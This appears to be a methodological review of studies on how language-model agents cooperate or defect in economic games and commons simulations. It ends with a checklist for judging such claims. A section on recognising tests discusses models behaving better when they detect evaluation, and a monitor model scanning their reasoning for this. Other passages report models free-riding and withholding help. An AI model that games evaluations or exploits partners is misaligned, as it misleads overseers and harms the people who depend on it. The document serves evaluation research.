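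*MoralReason* (2025) makes a related objection that the test games are too similar to the training game to establish generalization. In all of them, the model chooses one of two moves in a payoff table. It could succeed by applying a moral principle, or through a habit that covers a narrow family of prompts.

A simpler method is to show a model the right answers. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best choices for a selfish player and for a moral one, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. The training data came from a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. When the model plays that game, it is imitating its training data, so only its behavior in new situations can show what it learned.

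### Does reasoning make models free-ride?

Developers have trained many recent models to reason at length before answering, mostly on tasks unrelated to cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that such models cooperate less.

Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the agent's group. With all seven in one group, each token an agent contributed returned about 0.23 tokens to that agent. Agents also chose between a group without sanctions and one where members got 20 more tokens that they could use to reward or punish each other. Each token used this way raised another member's payoff by 1 or lowered it by 3. In the group with sanctions, if no one used them, each agent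 ended the round with 52 tokens when everyone contributed fully and 40 when no one contributed. The prompt did not give the agents a goal.

The table counts a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free riding.

| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
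| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. Agents whose cooperation declined appealed more often to free riding and game theory in their stated reasons, which fits this pattern. But the main result depends heavily on o1-mini, the only reasoning model with both frequent free riding and more than one run. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests.

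Other differences in training could explain the gap. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, while the comparison group included models from Meta and DeepSeek. Affonso tested 25 models in 38 games and found that a model's developer predicted cooperation better than whether the model reasoned did. Comparing the same model with and without extended thinking is a cleaner test than comparing unrelated models. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended thinking and 26.5% with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by half a percentage point.

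Affonso's widest contrast, between cooperation rates of 1.5% for GPT-5 nano and 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, needs more caution. The frontier models played only against fixed strategies, while the cheaper ones also played each other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected, so its average depends greatly on how often its partners cooperate.

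Reasoning may also help a model understand the game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, when reasoning, responded more strongly to a partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. In a game where cooperating was also the best selfish choice, only the reasoning models always cooperated. Older models may therefore have cooperated steadily partly because they failed to notice the incentives.

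That explanation is incomplete. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some capable models withheld help even in tasks where they lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 often wrote about leverage and bargaining positions, though the task had no market. GPT-4.1-mini rarely withheld anything on purpose and did badly because it lacked the skill.

Cooperation can decline even without written reasoning. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-4-Scout answered without reasoning and always contributed to a public good when shown no past rounds, but contributed only 68% of the time when shown 40. Llama-3.3-70B contributed every time in both conditions.

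Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, looked for the stage of training where this sensitivity to history appears. They compared three versions of models from seven open families, none above 8 billion parameters: the base model trained only to predict text, the version fine-tuned on example answers, and the final version, further optimized for preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds. In six two-choice games, showing the models 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after fine-tuning on examples and 11 in the final versions. Most of this effect was therefore present before any reinforcement learning.

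Post-training seems to have made the models better at following incentives, rather than simply destroying a cooperative nature. In these games, the immediate incentive is to defect. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 40 rounds visible, the base models cooperated about 54% of the time, close to chance, whether the benefits of cooperating were large or small. The final versions cooperated only about 10% of the time, but in most of the games they responded more to costs and benefits than the base models did.

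### What a training study needs

To show that training in a dilemma changed a model's disposition, a researcher needs to compare the trained model with the untrained one in the same harness. In Mao and Perrault's Harvest, the untrained model collected no apples when it had to choose single moves and about 77 when it used the menu. The trained model collected 98. Comparing that score with zero would credit training with the whole gain, when most of it came from the interface.

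The trained model should then play unseen games, including some where its habit gives the wrong answer. A model trained to cooperate should play at least one game in which cooperation lowers the joint payoff. A useful test for a model that has become greedy is a game in which helping does not lower its own payoff, since an agent that only follows its own payoff has no reason to refuse. At least one test, such as a shared fishery or a conversation about who does a chore, should look nothing like a payoff table.

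Language models should be tested with partners they did not encounter in training, for the same reasons that led to Melting Pot. These should include a generous partner and one trained to exploit the model. Piche and colleagues' shared-reward agents looked ideal until they were paired with a greedy partner.

Rewording the prompt takes little effort and helps show what a model has learned. Researchers can swap the action labels, reverse their order, change the story and remove any instruction to maximize points. If Tennant and colleagues had tested only the original labels, they would have overestimated what their models had learned.

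The easiest control to forget is a model trained on an unrelated task, such as arithmetic, with the same adapter, the same number of updates and similar prompts. It is needed because Liu and colleagues found that general post-training changed cooperation without any training in dilemmas. If the arithmetic model also begins to defect, the dilemma's rewards don't explain the change. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, used two related controls, one trained on game payoffs alone and one on random rewards. The largest morally trained model in that study lost about 11 points of accuracy on a standard ethics test.

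A payoff-only control also needs a partner against which selfish and moral rewards reinforce different moves. Singh's models trained against tit-for-tat, where a selfish player does best over many rounds by cooperating, so both rewards can reinforce the same moves. A partner that never retaliates would separate the two.

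## Judging what carries over to pretrained agents

A result from Cleanup or Harvest can be used to support claims ranging from how the game rewards its players to how a deployed model will treat strangers. Evidence that is ample for one claim may be nearly worthless for another, so a reader first has to work out which claim a study supports.

### Four claims of rising strength

| Claim | Example | What else has to be true |
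|---|---|---|
| The incentives reward defection | An agent with four cleaning partners earns more by eating than by joining them | The policies compared are fair examples of cooperating and defecting |
| A learning process finds defection | Agents trained on their own apples stop cleaning | Several runs agree, and the agents had learned how to clean |
| A model can, or cannot, cooperate | Five copies of a model keep the river clean | For "cannot": no reasonable prompt or harness would have changed the result |
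| A model tends to cooperate | The model does its share in most situations of this kind | The conduct survives new wording, partners and stakes, and the tests resemble the model's real work |

A model that cleans the river once has shown that it can, at least in that harness, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the prompt, the map or the memory may have caused it. In the Concordia contest, Smith and colleagues found that a scenario calling for persuasion, negotiation or coordination lowered the expected score by ten to twenty percentage points, but a better harness might have made that drop smaller.

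An agent that is able to cooperate also won't necessarily do so. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, where agents lost nothing by helping, groups of OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50% of the best possible result, while groups of the more capable o3 reached only 17%. This shows that greater capability doesn't always help, but it may still usually help. Across all eight models tested, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16, and with so few models, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8.

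### Why a result might carry over, and why it might not

The best argument for carry-over starts from the situation the agents face. Suppose five companies' agents draw on one computing budget, and each company judges its agent only on its own task. Restraint then hurts each agent's performance on its own task and mostly benefits the others, whatever kind of program the agent is. Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models, and it has already made them greedy in the games studied by Piche and colleagues. On this view, cooperative habits learned from text are only a starting point, and training will gradually remove them wherever defecting is rewarded.

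Sandbox findings may not carry over to pretrained agents, because a language model already has values from human writing and its developer has usually trained it further to play a particular character.

A reward described in a prompt also differs from a reward used in training because it doesn't change the model's weights. The Cleanup prompt of Guo and colleagues tells the agent, "Only the apples YOU eat count for you." The model may read this as an order, as a rule of a game in which taking is fair, or as one fact among several. A model that grabs apples under such a prompt may be playing the game it was given, much as a person can bluff at poker without being a liar.

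Both sides can accept that the incentives are real and that selfish training in a dilemma tends to produce defection. They disagree about whether a deployed model's training resembled such a dilemma. Rewarding a model for solving problems alone does not favor taking from others. But if the developer rewarded many agents individually in a shared environment, the results from small worlds are a direct warning about the model.

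Comparing one model before and after such training would help settle this, as would testing models on tasks very different from the training game. The training studies in the previous section mostly tested models on the same games or closely related ones. For now, a collapse among small agents justifies caution about training language models this way, but it is a poor reason to call a model already in use selfish.

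### The same game in other words

A tendency should persist when the same situation is described in different words. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* by having two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each copy had a persona, a description of the strategic character it was supposed to play. The researchers presented matching personas in plain, descriptive or tabular form. In separate comparisons, they reworded the game's introduction and changed the layout of the record of past rounds. The table gives the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points. Asterisks mark changes that were not statistically significant.

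| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Layout of the record | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain persona and 23.0% with the descriptive one, over 30 runs of each. Researchers who tested only one version would have concluded either that the model almost always cooperates or that it usually defects. Descriptive prose almost inevitably adds shades of meaning, so some of the change may be a reasonable response to the added content.

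The same change of persona also had a larger effect when two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other than when the model played fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, where it moved cooperation by 27 points on average. Two copies can amplify the change because each defection gives the other a reason to defect. Playing against a copy also enlarged the effect for the Claude and Gemini models, but reduced it for DeepSeek's.

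The story around a game also affects what models choose. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 written scenarios drawn from a catalog of AI risks. In one, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. Models cooperated in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios. When shown only the payoffs, without the story, they chose the selfish equilibrium about 91% of the time. Keeping the story but adding explicit payoffs lowered the share of socially best choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, while several others, including the GPT-5 family, fell by 15 to 30 points.

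Experiments that show models a bare payoff table may therefore understate how often the same models cooperate in a realistic setting. But the stories also add moral considerations that the table leaves out. An arms race, for example, endangers people who are not players, and a decent agent should take that into account. Ye and colleagues distinguish between conduct that changes with a feature that matters to the claim, such as who gets hurt, and conduct that changes with the format of a persona. In the first case the claim holds only under certain conditions, while in the second the result depends on how the researchers built the simulation.

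*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that presenting a game as sharing between friends rather than as business raises cooperation by about 31 points. The estimate uses cooperation rates reconstructed from earlier publications for only three models, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size.

People are also sensitive to such details. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) cites an experiment on the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. Players were less generous when the rules also let them take money. Context dependence alone therefore does not prove that an agent lacks dispositions. Dependence on formatting is stronger evidence of this, because it is hard to describe as a response to anything morally important.

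### Recognizing a test

A model that recognizes it is being tested might behave better than it would in real use. Cobben and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the reasoning of ten models for signs that they recognized the test and changed their behavior to pass it. It found such signs in 0.34% of samples on average, and in no more than 2% for any model.

This is reassuring about what the models wrote, but a model could recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning, and later models may be better at spotting one. The evidence also comes from realistic stories rather than gridworlds. The prompt used by Guo and colleagues includes the phrase "a grid world called Clean Up" in its first sentence, so the agent doesn't have to work out that the setting is artificial. It is uncertain whether the agent would act the same way if the consequences seemed real.

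A matched pair of tasks could address this. In one version, agents would play a commons game for points. In the other, they would do ordinary office work on a shared computing budget with the same limits and recovery rate, with no mention of a game. If a model shows restraint only in the game, its score there does not carry over, whatever its reasoning looks like. The office version would also require the model to notice the conflict for itself, which several models in *Discerning What Matters* did less well than people. Affonso says that transfer to natural-language dealings with real economic stakes still needs to be tested.

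### Repeatable is not the same as general

Within a fixed set-up, models are often consistent. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 models five times on 278 scenarios, a model repeated its usual choice in 92% of cases. The differences between models were also far too large to be noise. Claude Opus 4.5 made the socially best choice in 98% of Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, while Grok 4.1 Fast made it in 2%. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) repeated each of three conditions 30 times per model and found that most models' answers clustered tightly.

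LLM agents' habits are less consistent across tasks than within one. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) measured working habits, such as how often an agent goes from reasoning to planning. For eleven such habits, none of them moral, reliability within a task was between 0.85 and 0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while consistency across tasks was between 0.46 and 0.65. These agents do have habits that carry over between tasks, but a measurement from one task predicts behavior in the next only moderately well.

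Questionnaire scores can even be highly reliable for reasons unrelated to the trait being measured. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models personality and risk questionnaires designed for people. Some items point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool." An anxious person would agree with the first and disagree with the second, but models that agreed more with one tended to agree more with the other. On the personality questionnaire, a general tendency to answer toward one end of the scale accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% among people. The tendency was weaker in the ten proprietary models but still present.

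Games have the same weakness, which researchers can expose by swapping the labels of the moves. Suppose a model cooperates 90% of the time when cooperation is option A and 30% of the time when it is option B. Averaged over the two labelings, it cooperates 60% of the time but picks A 80% of the time, so its preference for the letter A is stronger than its preference for cooperating. A researcher who tried only the first labeling would report a 90% cooperation rate, and repeating the test with that labeling would make the result look more certain without correcting the error.

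### From games to shared work

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested directly whether models' conduct in games predicts their performance in teams. They had 41 open-weight models play six economic games, then put the same models in teams that analyzed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. They estimated how the reports' scores, which ranged from 0 to 1, varied with conduct in the games, controlling for general ability. Each entry below is the change in score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the conduct. An asterisk marks an estimate that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

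| Conduct in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort when the least effort sets everyone's payoff | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contributions toward averting a shared loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Giving to the group's public good | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Taking from a common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043* |
| Taking from a common pool, with sanctions | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
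| Withdrawing from a pool to build team output | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

The signs of the estimates are too mixed to support a simple version of the paper's conclusion that cooperative profiles robustly predict performance. Models that gave more to the public good wrote less accurate and less complete reports. The two common-pool games are nearly identical, yet their estimates for quality are large and opposite in sign, which suggests that the two measures rise and fall together and the analysis can't separate their effects.

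Only the results for withdrawals in the last game have the same direction for all three outcomes, and it is unclear whether withdrawing more or less is cooperative in that game. Under the game's formula, the two teams of five succeed if all ten players withdraw 6 units each and fail if they each withdraw 5, so a model that withdraws very little makes it harder for both teams to succeed.

The study also effectively compares only 41 models. Its analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and condition, but each model's behavior in the games is the same across all its conditions. The published equation has no term for what the runs of one model share beyond the measured traits, which probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are. A complete report also doesn't show that the agents treated each other well. The study gives some reason to use games when choosing models for teamwork,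 but very little reason to use them to predict which agents will exploit others.

### Copies of one model

Many experiments fill every place with copies of the same model, whose choices are correlated because they reason alike. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma used in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), where mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability p. Then

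average payoff when cooperating = 2p

average payoff when defecting = p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

Agents that cooperate do better on average once p exceeds 3/4. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a reason to cooperate, since neither agent's choice causes the other's. The argument may still influence models, since the paper reports that telling them how similar their partner is can induce cooperation. A model that cooperates for this reason expects its partner to choose as it does, which gives it no reason to be kind to a partner whose choices aren't linked to its own.

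Reasoning alike helps agents most when they should all do the same thing. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), model copies that knew they shared an identity but could not communicate beat the equilibrium payoff in most two-player games. Open-weight models did worse than equilibrium in games where players have to choose different actions, and most models did worse than equilibrium in team games with three possible actions. This fits Melting Pot's universalization tests, where copies of one prosocial agent did well in Harvest but badly in Cleanup.

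Results from copies of one model apply to a common situation, in which a company runs many instances of the same model. They are less useful for predicting how different models behave together. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the models made the socially best choice 6 points less often on average, and the most cooperative ones took most of the losses. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that language-model agents perform just as well with unfamiliar partners in games where everyone shares a goal. Conflicting interests may therefore matter more than unfamiliarity.

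### One inference, worked through

In Guo and colleagues' mixed Cleanup team, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of its four teammates almost stopped. Generosity is one possible explanation, but at least five others also fit.

| Explanation | Why it is plausible | Run that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| It followed the prompt | The prompt says that cleaning "helps everyone", and neither sample reply shows an agent eating | Drop the sentence and use samples of harvesting |
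| It had a specialist's job | Its notes say that three teammates lightened waste and that its "best role" was clearing what they left | Give every agent all the tool recipes at the start |
| It misjudged the payoffs | Agents never see each other's scores | Report what each agent cleaned and ate after every trial |
| Cleaning paid | If nobody cleans, nobody eats | Add scripted teammates that keep the river clean enough for apples |
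| Chance | The team played only three configurations | Repeat with many new configurations |

If Claude's share of the work falls to about a fifth once everyone knows the recipes, specialization explains the imbalance. If Claude keeps cleaning after seeing that idle teammates eat more, it is not cleaning just because it misread the payoffs. If it still cleans when scripted teammates already do enough, self-interest is a poor explanation, but Claude may be following the prompt unless the first run rules that out.

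Three configurations provide some evidence that the models differ. If all five models were equally likely to do the most cleaning each time, the same model would come first in all three by luck only 4% of the time. But three runs are too few to estimate how large the difference is or how often it would reverse.

The term "free-rode" also needs checking. Guo and colleagues measure a team's cleaning by the waste cells each agent clears, so lightening dark waste doesn't count, even though it is necessary work. If the mixed team's shares use the same measure, some teammates did more than their scores reflect, and Claude's share looks larger because its job was the last step.

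In three of the study's configurations, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the clearing among four other models, under a prompt that made its own apples the goal. This shows that it can keep doing this work when others stop, but whether it tends to is unknown. It doesn't always keep cooperating when others stop, since in Harvest it stopped sparing apples when its rivals took them.

### A checklist for readers

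Ye and colleagues propose that researchers state their claim, register in advance which changes they will test, and then narrow the claim to fit the results. A reader can check a paper or press report in much the same way.

1. **Claim.** Is it about incentives, a learning process, an ability or a tendency? Does the headline make a stronger claim than the experiment?
2. **Instructions.** Did the prompt tell the model to maximize its own score, name the game or show sample moves?
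3. **Skill.** Could the agent see the problem and carry out the helpful action? How did random and scripted agents do?
4. **Payoffs.** Did helping really cost the agent anything, given what the others were doing?
5. **Wording.** Did the result survive swapped labels, a new story and a different format?
6. **Partners.** Were they copies, strangers or exploiters, and did the model know?
7. **Runs.** How many independent groups were there? Ignore the number of steps, and treat a striking quotation from an agent's notes as one example.
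8. **Realism.** Did anyone observe the same conduct in work that did not look like a game?
9. **Version.** Do the model, its settings and its harness match the product the report is about?
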